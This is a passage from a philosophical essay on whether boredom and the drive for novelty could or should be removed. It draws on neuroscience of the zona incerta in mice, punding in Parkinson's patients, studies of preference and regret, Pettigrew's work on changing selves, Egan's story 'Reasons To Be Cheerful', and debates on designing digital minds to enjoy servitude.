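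Banning dangerous newcomers might require a static society, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself. He prefers to change incentives, for instance by taxing some ways of living and subsidising others. He argues that this would work only under a single power with no outside competitors, which he calls a singleton. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. Contented people could then stop exploring without losing what they had, while restless people could carry on. Somebody would still have to watch for new threats, and a mind with no interest in the unfamiliar would be poorly suited to that.

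## What brain research and behaviour show

Most arguments about changing the drive for novelty assume that an engineer could do so and leave the rest of the mind alone. Nobody has tried this in people, but neuroscientists have made mice more or less interested in new things by switching small groups of brain cells on and off. Their results give some idea of how separable the drive is from the rest of the mind.

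### Turning curiosity up and down

A mouse approaches food, prey or a new toy in much the same way, so its behaviour doesn't easily reveal whether it is curious or hungry. *A brain circuit for curiosity* (Ahmadlou) describes a simple solution, which was to let each mouse choose freely between two things without training it or rewarding either choice.

Researchers found that the decision to investigate depended on cells in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, when they made this region more active, mice spent more time with other mice and new objects than with familiar objects and food. When they silenced the cells, the mice investigated less deeply and for less time. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, adds that the circuit affected only a higher level of information-seeking and left a lower level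 unchanged. A mouse with the circuit silenced would presumably still sniff a new object before losing interest.

*A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar finding in monkeys. The monkeys could look at a familiar object for a chance to see a new one, with no other reward. When a new object was likely to follow, many cells in the zona incerta became active before the monkeys moved their eyes, and inactivating the region made them seek novelty less. Many of the dopamine cells that neuroscientists associate with seeking rewards didn't seem to control this behaviour. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove the cellist's preference for unplayed music without reducing her enjoyment of the suite.

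Differences among individual rats support the same conclusion. Hughson, Horvath and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits*, report that a rat's novelty-seeking is independent of how strongly it comes to want the cues that signal a reward.

But the zona incerta affects more than the drive for novelty. The review *Zona incerta* reports that stimulating its inhibitory cells (cells that quieten others) can make mice binge, and that destroying them makes mice eat less and lose weight. The same type of cell also plays a part in hunting. Shutting these cells down in the cellist might take away her appetite for food as well as her interest in new sonatas.

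Some of the effect may also come from movement. Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, found that the region promotes exploration through a pathway to a part of the brainstem that regulates walking and running. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* reports a broader link to movement. The inhibitory cells signalled that a mouse was moving, whether it was exploring or pursuing a goal, and damaging or manipulating them changed its movements but had little effect on its overall performance. It isn't yet clear how to reconcile this with Ahmadlou's results. Researchers also know little about what the region does in people, because it lies too deep for brain scans to measure easily.

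### Losing the new or keeping the old

Given a choice, mice normally spend more time with a stranger than with a companion they know. *Dopamine control of social novelty preference is constrained by an interpeduncular-tegmentum circuit* (Molas, Freels and colleagues, 2024) describes this behaviour in 32 male mice. They visited the two about equally often but stayed longer on each visit to the stranger. A group of cells in the midbrain became more active as a visit to the familiar mouse ended, which suggests they may help end such visits.

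The researchers then made these cells sensitive to light and silenced them in eight mice whenever the mouse came close to either companion. These mice stayed longer with the familiar companion than eight controls did, but their interest in the stranger didn't change significantly.

This is much more like removing habituation than removing the preference for novelty. The mice were still interested in strangers, but they lost interest in old companions more slowly. The usual score in such experiments compares time with the stranger to time with the companion, so it falls whether a mouse cares less about the new or more about the old. Similarly, if the cellist started playing the suite as often as new pieces, we couldn't tell from her concert diary whether she cared less about new pieces or more about the suite.

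The same problem complicates a second experiment. Rashid, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A ventral hippocampal-lateral septum pathway regulates social novelty preference*, used a drug to silence a different pathway in 20 mice, which then divided their time evenly between a stranger and a mouse they had lived with for three days. The silencing seems to have made whichever mouse was nearby more interesting, without reducing interest in strangers. When the researchers used light to silence the pathway only while a mouse was near its old companion, the preference for strangers also disappeared. When they silenced it near one of two strangers, the mice preferred that stranger.

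*The Anterior BNST Is Required for Novelty-Driven Social Interaction* (Jacobs, Aholt and colleagues, 2026) reports that male mice need this brain region for the social interaction that novelty normally prompts. The region may therefore contribute to the drive for novelty.

Rashid and colleagues also found that their pathway affected only how mice responded to other mice. Silencing it near a new object didn't make the object more attractive. Silencing it also didn't change the mice's preference for familiar food, which is usual in mice. So a mouse doesn't have a single general taste for novelty that an engineer could turn down. If people are similar, an edit might leave the cellist eager to meet strangers but indifferent to music she hadn't played, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a mind that has lost the whole drive for novelty, and removing all of it might take many separate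 edits.

### Mice that hold on

Ahmadlou's later work comes closer to the endless loop that Yudkowsky fears. In *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025) put mice among 20 small, unfamiliar objects and filmed them for two minutes. Sometimes a mouse grabbed, carried or bit one or two objects for a long time, sometimes it hurried from one object to the next, and sometimes it ignored them all and sat or wandered about. Ordinary mice spent roughly equal time in each of these three states.

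The researchers then silenced the inhibitory cells in the median raphe, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. In ten sessions, five mice spent most of their time absorbed in one or a few objects and almost none exploring or idling. Two seconds of silencing was enough to start this behaviour, even in a mouse that had been ignoring the objects.

When mice could also switch the cells off themselves by poking their noses into one of two holes, they strongly preferred that hole. Silencing the cells even outweighed fear. Ordinary mice made a few cautious approaches to an object coated with a chemical found in fox urine, and often fled. Mice with the cells silenced approached it far more often, didn't flee, and sometimes grabbed or bit it, which ordinary mice never do.

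Ahmadlou and colleagues conclude that the silencing makes whatever the mouse is doing seem highly positive, which resembles Pearce's happiness that never wears off. Their evidence has the same weakness as his evidence from rats with electrodes, because it shows that the mice wanted the silencing but not that they liked it. A mouse biting an object that smells of fox might be delighted with it, or might only be unable to leave it alone. The sessions were also far too short to show whether the effect would last.

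Pearce told Philosophy Now that the image of those rats frantically pressing levers is deceptive, and the mouse experiments give some support to his view that euphoria can go with exploring. When the researchers activated a second type of cell in the median raphe, the mice hurried between objects, left the arm of a maze where they had learned to find food, and poked their noses into holes that had nothing to do with their task. They also preferred the hole that switched these cells on. Mice will therefore seek out a state that makes them explore as well as one that makes them stay put, and at least in mice, whether an attractive state leaves the animal stuck in one behaviour seems to depend on which cells produce it.

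Having stopped exploring did the first group little harm while the best option stayed the best, but put them at a disadvantage when that changed. When they could choose among three options with different chances of a reward, they strongly preferred the best one and stopped trying the others, as someone at a stable optimum would. In another test, the researchers moved food from the arm of a maze where it had always been to the other arm. Eight ordinary mice began to try the new arm, while five mice with the cells silenced were more likely to keep going to the empty one.

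Silencing a third type of cell, which releases serotonin, made mice ignore the objects and complete fewer rounds of a task that earned them water. The mice also avoided the hole that triggered the silencing. These cells had responded strongly the first time a mouse handled a new object, but not later, so an engineer targeting the brain's response to novelty might well choose them. A cellist altered this way would probably resemble the apathetic person on the sofa more than a contented musician. When the researchers repeatedly activated an input that suppresses these cells' responses, mice lost some of their preference for sugar water, which suggests they enjoyed it less.

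The cells that make a mouse persist, explore or give up are therefore side by side, and changing any of them in these ways also changed how attractive its situation was to the mouse. Separating the drive for novelty from feeling may be much harder here than the monkey experiments suggest.

### People who can't stop sorting

In 1994 a doctor named Friedman described a 65-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who spent a huge amount of time adding up tables of numbers for no obvious reason. *Punding Behavior as a Red Flag for Dementia* recounts the case. The man was taking levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Doctors call his behaviour punding. It usually involves handling, sorting, collecting or dismantling ordinary objects for hours, and it also occurs in some people who regularly take amphetamines or cocaine.

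Punding is uncommon, though doctors probably miss some cases because patients are embarrassed to mention it. The review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* gives rates from 1.4 per cent of unselected patients to 14 per cent of patients on higher doses of levodopa. *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding* found it in 10 of 186 patients. For eight of the ten, the activity was closely related to an old job or hobby. In seven, the onset was linked to a change in medication and came within six months of a dose increase. Punding was also worse at higher doses in these patients, but ten people is a very small sample, and *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* cites research that found no such link.

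*Compulsive Drumming Induced by Dopamine Agonists in Parkinson's Disease* (Vitale, Trojano and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient very like the cellist. He developed an irrepressible need to drum after he started taking pramipexole, a drug that imitates dopamine. He had not been taking too much of his medication, and he had no other psychiatric symptoms.

People who pund don't seem to get bored with the task, if boredom means wanting to be engaged and failing. They are intensely fascinated by it, and become irritable or anxious if someone interrupts them. But they don't seem to enjoy it much. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease* says that pleasure doesn't drive the behaviour, and that patients know it is inappropriate but may carry on even when it injures them. The review of impulse control disorders says that patients often find it unrewarding and disruptive, but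 that some don't realise anything is wrong, so a carer may notice first. Patients also lose sleep, and their relationships suffer.

A person who never tires of an activity is not necessarily happy doing it. Peer loves making his table legs, but a man who sorts screws all night may only be unable to stop. If the cellist's dial worked like these drugs, she might play the suite for the hundred-thousandth time with complete absorption but little pleasure, and get angry when anyone interrupted her. A hedonist would then have as much reason as Yudkowsky to reject the dial.

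Other ways of removing boredom might not have this result. These patients have a brain disease, and their drugs act on many parts of the brain. Most people who take the drugs never pund. The cases show only that people can be absorbed in an activity without enjoying it, so an engineer would have to check for both absorption and enjoyment.

The punding cases also complicate Pearce's hope that dopamine will keep happy people exploring. Molas and colleagues give him some support: when they stimulated dopamine cells in mice, the mice spent more time with strangers but not with familiar companions. But six of the ten patients who punded also had sexual compulsions, and a few of those six had compulsions involving food or gambling as well. Treatment that raises dopamine can apparently leave the same person chasing excitement in one part of life and repeating a pointless task in another. Engineers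 who wanted to create restless, curious happiness would need to do something more precise than raise dopamine.

### Variety at the expense of enjoyment

Even if engineers could remove the drive cleanly, the cellist might not want them to. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) reports that people often switched to a song they liked less, although they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. This counts against the hedonist's expectation that people seek variety only as long as it makes them feel better.

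The researchers found no evidence that the less-liked songs made up for being less enjoyable by keeping the favourites fresh. When people looked back on whole sequences of songs, however, they preferred the varied ones, even though these included songs they liked less.

People who value novelty for its own sake can say the listeners gave up a little pleasure for something they cared about more. A hedonist can answer that looking back is also an experience, and that a varied evening may give more pleasure in memory than it loses at the time. The hedonist could also say the listeners misjudged what they would enjoy. If they chose variety for the sake of memory, the dial might make each of the cellist's evenings more enjoyable but leave her with duller memories of the decade, unless the engineers also edited how she felt about those memories.

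Bored people sometimes choose unpleasant experiences. Danckert and Elpidorou describe experiments in which people who had grown bored with pleasant images tended to choose unpleasant ones next, and people bored with unpleasant images tended to choose pleasant ones. In *Just think*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button they could press to give themselves an electric shock. All of them had felt the shock beforehand. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

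In later experiments that replicated the result, bored people shocked themselves more often than sad people did, so unpleasant mood alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

The participants already knew what the shock felt like, so this result doesn't show how much people value new experiences. Danckert and Elpidorou think it may show how much it bothers people to miss out on other activities. They cite another experiment, in which some people sat in a bare room and others in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they weren't allowed to touch. The second group reported more boredom. If boredom depends partly on what else a person could be doing, it might ease at a stable optimum, where nothing better is available. But people in the bare room were bored too, and some broke the rules by getting up and pacing.

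The shock results support Pearce more than Yudkowsky. Choosing pain over another ten minutes of boredom is strong evidence that boredom is unpleasant, and if a dial removed only the bad feeling, participants would presumably not press the button. They might not defend their choice if asked later, so it provides little evidence about whether novelty is one of their terminal values. The song choices are better evidence that it is, because nobody listening to a favourite song needed to escape from it.

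Novelty can also affect people who aren't trying to escape anything. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* found that seeing new images made people act faster, even though they had nothing to gain by it. This shows the drive for novelty works without a reward, but a reflex could have the same effect, and people wouldn't necessarily value a reflex.

### Better the second time than expected

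People may also seek new things because they underestimate how much they would enjoy repeating old ones. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), O'Brien reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating it, while others repeated it. The second group enjoyed the repeat more than the first group predicted, even when it was less enjoyable than the first time.

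Later studies in the series showed that this mistake led people to give something up to avoid repeating an experience, although they would have enjoyed the repeat at least as much as the new alternative. At least some of the demand for novelty therefore comes from wrong predictions about how much people will enjoy a repeat, which may help Hanson's case. A cellist who dreads playing the suite again tomorrow may be wrong about how it will feel, and she could find out by playing it, without altering her capacity for boredom.

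But O'Brien's explanation for why repeats were better than expected favours Yudkowsky. The gap was larger for more complex things, and it depended largely on how much people discovered that they had missed the first time, and less on how much easier the second encounter was. Someone watching a film again notices a glance between two characters, or understands an early scene because she knows the ending. By Yudkowsky's definition this is novelty, since there is still something to learn. The finding also partly vindicates the commenters who defended rewatching *King Kong*.

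These discoveries presumably run out. A second visit to a museum shows that people give up on things too soon, but not what the hundred-thousandth visit would be like. Research on how enjoyment fades with repetition is better evidence for that.

### What people say they would choose

*Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020) describes a psychologically rich life as one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful one and a psychologically rich one. Only about 7 to 17 per cent chose the psychologically rich one, depending on the country.

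If novelty accounted for most of what people value, that number should be higher. But the question doesn't test Yudkowsky's argument, which is about losing novelty altogether. People had to choose one good thing over two others, and someone who would give up some variety for happiness may not be willing to give up all of it. Most people would probably choose food over music too, but still not want a future without music.

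The same researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Far more people seem to regret missing this kind of life than put it first. Regret is an imperfect guide, though, because people who regret not moving to Paris are comparing their actual lives with an imagined life there in which nothing went wrong.

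Philosophy Now reports a poll for the BBC series *The Happiness Formula* in which 72 per cent of people said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. In the same poll, 81 per cent wanted the government's main aim to be the greatest happiness instead of the greatest wealth. Most people seem to think happiness is very important but don't want to get it from a drug.

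Refusing the pill is awkward for hedonists, because if happiness is all that matters, a harmless pill should be as good a source as any. But it isn't evidence about novelty in particular. People might refuse because they want to earn their happiness, because they think sadness is sometimes appropriate, or because they doubt that any drug is free of side effects. Some may have ignored the terms of the question, as some people did with the experience machine.

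A more useful survey would ask about each of the four edits separately. Many people who refuse a happiness pill might accept a dial that removed the misery of a dull meeting, and people who would gladly keep a favourite song fresh might be horrified at losing all interest in new songs. The respondents would still have the drive for novelty, though, and it probably affects how attractive they find a life without it. Someone who had already lost the drive might be just as reluctant to regain it.

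## Who may make the change, and for whom

The cellist may dread becoming someone with no interest in new music, but afterwards she will be glad she changed. If she refuses the edit, she will probably be glad of that too. Her choice determines which judgement she ends up with, which complicates the seemingly natural idea of letting her judge for herself. The problem gets harder when somebody else chooses for her, and it changes again when the mind doesn't exist yet.

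### Two conditions on a future worth hoping for

In his essay on Elina Makropulos, Williams argues that a person could look forward to an endless life only if she is the one who lives it and it is suitably related to the aims that make her want to survive now.

The cellist would probably meet the first condition under any of the four edits. If she stopped minding repetition, she would change less than many religious converts do. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) says a person most clearly survives a radical change as herself when it adds abilities without taking any away, and she still uses her old ones from time to time. The change is also gradual, and she chooses each step freely and competently. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the change fits the story of her life. Bostrom doesn't insist on all of this, because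 he thinks we should judge such changes no more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

The edits differ in how well they meet the second condition. Removing only the bad feeling of boredom leaves her aims as they were, though she may pursue them less if she needed the discomfort to motivate her. Removing habituation also leaves her aims unchanged at first, but a sonata she means to learn one day will always compete with a suite she never tires of. The effect of retuning boredom depends on the direction. If she wants to live on to become a better musician, tying boredom more closely to learning serves that aim, while making her content with the thousandth identical performance undermines it.

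By this test, removing the preference for novelty is the most dangerous of the four edits, although not for everyone. If she wants another thousand years to hear what people will compose, the edit removes her reason for wanting them, but it removes very little if she wants the time for being with her husband and playing Bach.

Bostrom points out that a person who needs sleep has a reason to sleep, but no reason in that need to remain someone who needs it. He contrasts this with a Mr Bloggs, who does have a reason not to become posthuman, because his deepest commitment is never to go against his wife's most central wishes, and one of those is that he not become posthuman. The drive for novelty could be like either case. Someone who buys new novels only because the old ones have gone stale could lose the drive as happily as she could lose the need for sleep. Someone who thinks discovery is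 the point of being alive is more like Bloggs, and Yudkowsky's argument rests on the assumption that most people share her view.

Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent, and hardly remember being infants, yet we don't think it is bad for a child to grow up. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who objects to change as such, but it gives less support to removing the drive for novelty, since growing up mostly gives people more to be interested in. Bostrom himself says an extremely long life will become static or repetitive unless mental growth continues.

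### When the edit produces its own approval

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses how to choose when the choice may change what one values. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change how much he valued time with his friends. One of his imaginary cases shows that later approval can be poor evidence that a choice was right. Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. She plainly ought to wait, even though she would be glad she hadn't if she conceived now, because she would probably come to love that particular child too much to swap them for any other.

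In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, Pettigrew discusses a related worry of Paul and Sunstein's. People's later approval may not show that a nudge was legitimate, because if it led to an experience that changed their values, they may approve only because of that change. Approval after an edit to the drive for novelty would fail as evidence for the same reason, since an engineer who can make the cellist love one suite forever can presumably also make her love having had the operation.

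The cellist's refusal beforehand isn't decisive either. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. The able-bodied don't foresee how much they would adapt. He also compares us to children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. The cellist may be making the same kind of mistake if she imagines the edited life as a prison, since she won't feel trapped in it.

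It matters why a person refuses to have her boredom removed. If she is wrong about how the edited life would feel, experience can correct her. But she may refuse because she thinks she would be missing something, however content she felt. Her later contentment doesn't answer that objection, because she predicted it, and it can't show that feeling is all that matters.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses a similar case, the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes preferences that adjust in this way, without the person noticing, from those she deliberately changes. If the cellist turns the dial knowingly, she isn't deceiving herself as the fox is. Elster's distinction therefore removes one objection to edits that people choose for themselves, but not to edits that somebody secretly puts in the water supply.

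*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that a preference shaped by circumstances can still be rational, and that the person's own appraisal of it helps to show whether it is. This is sensible for someone who moved to a village because she couldn't afford the city and now, on reflection, loves it. It helps less when an edit also changes the appraisal. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) makes this objection to the idea that people should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. Pettigrew now prefers his child-free preferences, but if he adopted a child, he would come to prefer a parent's. Likewise, the cellist now wants to be someone who wants new music, but after the edit she would want to be someone who doesn't.

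### Counting both selves

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. He argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count, so how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant.

The cellist is luckier, since she will be happy with whatever she chooses, but Bykvist's principle could still favour the edit. If she goes ahead, she loves her life for centuries, apart from some dread at the start. If she refuses, she likes her life most of the time but is sometimes bored. Under this principle, her horror at an edited life doesn't count if she never leads it. The rule is attractive for marriage, where feelings respond to how the marriage is going, but much less so when an engineer can set the feelings directly. The best choice under the rule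 is then whichever life has the strongest approval built in.

Pettigrew would give both selves a say. He treats a person as a group of successive selves and takes a weighted average of how much each one values an outcome, counting the future selves that the outcome would bring about. Suppose the cellist now values an unedited future at 8 and an edited one at 2, and her edited self would value the edited future at 10. If she refuses, suppose her later selves agree with her, so refusing scores 8. If later selves get a share *w* of the weight, the edit scores:

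2 × (1 − w) + 10 × w

This is more than 8 when *w* is more than three-quarters. A being with thousands of years ahead of it might well give its later selves that much weight, in which case it should accept an edit it now hates.

The result is also easy to manipulate. If the engineer makes the edited cellist value her life at 1,000, the edit wins as soon as later selves get about 0.6 per cent of the weight. One way to prevent this is to put all the selves on the same scale. The "Zero-One Rule" discussed in Pettigrew's book does this by counting each self's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. With only these two options, refusing scores 1, because all the selves she will have if she refuses approve of it. The edit scores only *w*, the weight of her later selves, because her present self objects. So refusing wins unless her present self has no weight.

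That makes the cellist's present wishes count for a lot, but only while she still has them. If refusing would leave her like Elina, wishing she had accepted, then refusing scores 1 − *w*, and the edit scores higher whenever her later selves get more than half the weight. A healthy forty-year-old who loves novelty therefore has a much better reason to refuse than someone who foresees centuries of accurate, incurable boredom. Neither scale determines how much weight her later selves should get, and a small change in that weight can reverse the answer.

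### A man who sets his own pleasures

In Egan's *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997), a man named Mark has to choose how much he enjoys everything. When he is twelve, a brain tumour floods him with a natural chemical that signals happiness, and he is quite cheerful about the prospect of dying. The treatment that saves him kills the brain cells that respond to the chemical, and for the next eighteen years he can enjoy nothing.

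A researcher called Durrani then fills the dead regions with an artificial network. She built it from records of the brains of 4,000 dead men, and wherever the men's connections differed, the network includes every version. She expects it to pare itself down to fit Mark, but after a few days it stops changing. Mark now loves everything. He scores no piece of music below 18 out of 20, and he finds every face beautiful.

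Mark still feels fear and sorrow, and he reacts normally to pictures of disease and starvation, so he isn't a wirehead in the usual sense. But because he likes everything, he has no tastes of his own. He therefore asks Durrani to turn the network off, and she offers to let him shape it instead. When he asks whether her ethics committee will choose his favourite foods and his career, she is scandalised. Only he will have the controls, which he sees as sliders at the bottom of his visual field.

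He tries setting some Beethoven at 10 instead of 19, and the music is still pleasant but no longer moves him. He makes fruit the only food he craves. He takes up running, and is careful not to make it so enjoyable that he would fail to notice an injury. He also gives himself two rules, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone.

Those rules permit more than Mark expects. He realises that he could turn up his satisfaction with being alone until he wanted nothing more, without deceiving himself or hurting anybody. Peer, at his lathe, could say the same. Honesty and harmlessness may be enough to make an edit permissible, but Mark can't use them to choose among the permissible lives.

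Mark chooses love. He turns his interest in people down to 3 or 4, where they interest him hardly more than pieces of wood, and then raises it slowly while a stranger named Julia browses in the bookshop where he works. The higher the setting, the more he wants to raise it. He keeps to the limits he set in advance, but within minutes he breaks a promise to himself not to approach her.

A control over boredom could have the same flaw. A cellist who makes the suite more absorbing will be less inclined to stop playing and question the change. She could set limits beforehand, as Mark does, or arrange for every change to take effect a week after she asks for it. The delay would keep her from using the control to escape a dull afternoon when boredom was prompting her to do something else.

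Julia leaves after thinking about what Mark told her. He could use the sliders to make himself happy about it at once, but he lets himself grieve. He also realises that even if he gave up the controls, he would never forget where his feelings came from. Someone who changes a setting can have it restored more easily than she can forget the change. Mark eventually decides that he isn't so different from anyone else, since everyone has to build a life from inherited tastes. That seems a fair answer to the claim that chosen feelings must be false. The cellist has an advantage over him because she already has tastes and aims to guide her when she sets the dial.

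### No going back

Pearce expects the move to lasting happiness to happen only once. He says "there can be no going back", and that people who choose lifelong bliss also choose a lifetime without second thoughts. He doesn't think anyone will have to be forced, because he believes anyone who tries both ways of living will choose the happier one. He therefore thinks critics who refuse even a brief trial are arguing from ignorance. He also asks what right traditionalists would have to force other people to go on suffering.

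His manifesto is less permissive toward people who want to keep the old emotions. It predicts that future societies may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary states of mind because doing so would be cruel. A person who wanted her boredom back could then be asking for something illegal. There is a real argument for such a law if she wants to give a child the capacity for misery, but a much weaker one if she wants it only for herself.

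Pearce takes seriously the worry that humanity might get stuck in a state better than today's but far from the best. He replies that even this would be a great improvement, and asks by whose criteria it would fall short, since its inhabitants would be sublimely fulfilled. But their fulfilment wouldn't show that they had reached the best state, any more than Deborah's love for her child shows that she was right not to wait. If there is a serious chance of a mistake, even a hedonist should prefer a change that people can undo.

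Pearce's own argument from experience therefore supports reversible trials. Suppose the cellist loses her preference for novelty for one year, and then a timer restores it. She would remember both lives and could decide between them with the preference back in place.

Pettigrew describes a more ordinary version of this arrangement. He would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want thirty, so he can install an app beforehand that logs him off after five. The timer does the same for the cellist. But Pettigrew's usual preferences will return once he logs off, with or without the app, while the cellist might never want her old preferences back without the timer.

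When the year ends, she may be lucid and content, and may beg to stay as she is. If the timer runs anyway, it will edit her against her will. She agreed to the timer beforehand, but Pettigrew asks why the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control over later decisions. The objection is stronger after a century than after a month, because in a century she might have built a whole life around her new preferences. Trials should therefore be short, at least at first.

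Suppose the timer ends the edit, and a few months later she asks to have it back permanently. Her request would be better evidence than anything she said during the trial, because she now knows what the edited life is like and can miss novelty again. But she may only crave the edit. Pearce says giving up such bliss would be unendurably traumatic, and admits this sounds almost like a definition of addiction. As with the rats, wanting to go back doesn't prove that she liked it. She would need time for any craving to pass before she decided.

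People would be more likely to reverse some edits than others. A cellist who had lost only the bad feeling of boredom would still be drawn to new experiences, and might want to feel bored again out of curiosity. One who had lost the preference for novelty would have no such curiosity, and one whose pleasures never faded would have little reason to give them up. These last two edits most need a way back, but the people who had them would be the least likely to use it.

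This also makes a mixed society hard to maintain, even without competition between the two kinds of mind. Suppose everyone starts unedited, 1 per cent of the unedited switch every decade, and nobody switches back. After a thousand years about 37 per cent are still unedited, and after five thousand years about one person in 150 is. If one edited person in a thousand returned each decade, the unedited share would settle at about 9 per cent. A society that wanted to keep both ways of life could offer everyone an occasional trial of the other. It would also need some unedited people in charge of the equipment, since people with no interest in going back might neglect it.

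### Choosing for somebody else

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the transhumanist position that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements they use, and that parents should normally be able to choose enhancements for their future children. Pearce expects parents to choose how happy their children will tend to be.

People often misjudge what others would want. Bostrom cites a study that asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up for excellent health. About 41 per cent wouldn't give up any, and the people who would have decided for them overestimated how much time the patients would trade. Somebody choosing for the cellist could easily make the opposite mistake and assume that she minds her boredom less than she does, which is a good reason to ask her whenever she can answer.

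Employers and governments may also have bad motives. Boredom makes people leave dull jobs, so an employer would benefit from workers who couldn't feel it. Pearce answers a similar fear by arguing that happiness makes people harder to dominate. He says serotonin-raising drugs increase animals' status in their group and can lead them to reject a subordinate role, while depression goes with submission. He may be right about mood, but a worker can be confident and cheerful and still never tire of sorting parcels. His argument therefore applies much better to a general rise in happiness than to the removal of boredom.

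Parents usually have better motives, and no child chooses her own temperament. But a child born unable to want anything new can't later decide that she would have liked to. If her parents remove only the misery of boredom, she can still make that decision, so their choice is easier to defend than removing the drive for novelty.

### Minds that never had it

If engineers create a mind without boredom, nobody loses anything. There is no earlier self to dread the change or ask whether the future will be hers, so Williams's two conditions don't apply.

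*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) argues that conscious digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. One reason is that human pleasures fade through satiation and boredom, and engineers could design minds whose pleasures don't. If well-being is what matters, there is a strong case for creating such minds, and perhaps for giving them most of the world's resources. Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise, since a very small share of a much richer world might give humans most of what they want.

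A designer who followed this reasoning to its conclusion might not create anybody. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* warns that the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate isolated moments of it that belong to no lasting being. Nobody would exist long enough to get bored. These moments are also a more extreme version of Yudkowsky's endless loop. His objection applies fully to new minds, because it concerns how much value the future contains and doesn't depend on anyone losing something.

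A choice can be unacceptable even if it has no victim. If Deborah doesn't wait to conceive, her child can't complain that waiting would have been better for them, because a different child would have been born. Most people still think she should wait. Similarly, engineers who could create either a contented mind that explores or an equally contented one that never does might have good reason to prefer the first, even though the second would have no complaint. A hedonist will say the two minds are equally good.

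The sharpest disagreement is about minds that people create to enjoy drudgery. Petersen (2007), in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude*, defends making intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. A robot made to love doing laundry would spend its days doing what it most wants to do, and its makers wouldn't have frustrated any other ambition, because it never had one. Petersen thinks few ethical theories can easily explain what would be wrong with this. It isn't enough to object that somebody else gave the robot its love of laundry, because humans didn't choose their basic desires either.

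Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that if an artificial mind deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, its makers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they might impose. They are especially worried about minds that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators' benefit. That freedom would be of little use to a robot that could leave the laundry room but was never bored by laundry or attracted to anything unfamiliar. To give it a real chance of finding other values, its makers would have to leave it a motive to look for them, such as curiosity, which needn't be unpleasant.

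*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2025) argues that designing artificial minds with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The designer's purpose seems to matter. Evolution gave people their desires for no purpose, whereas a company that designs a robot never to tire of doing laundry profits from the robot's contentment. The robot's approval of its life is then even weaker evidence than the edited cellist's approval of hers, because she chose the edit when she could still have refused, while the robot has only ever had the opinion its makers gave it.

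This objection is strongest against minds made for somebody else's use. It is weaker when a designer creates a being that loves one activity forever and asks nothing of that being. Such a being might live much like Aristotle's god, and nobody would be exploiting it. Anyone who still thinks the designer should have given it a taste for new things has to argue that this would make its life, or the world, better.
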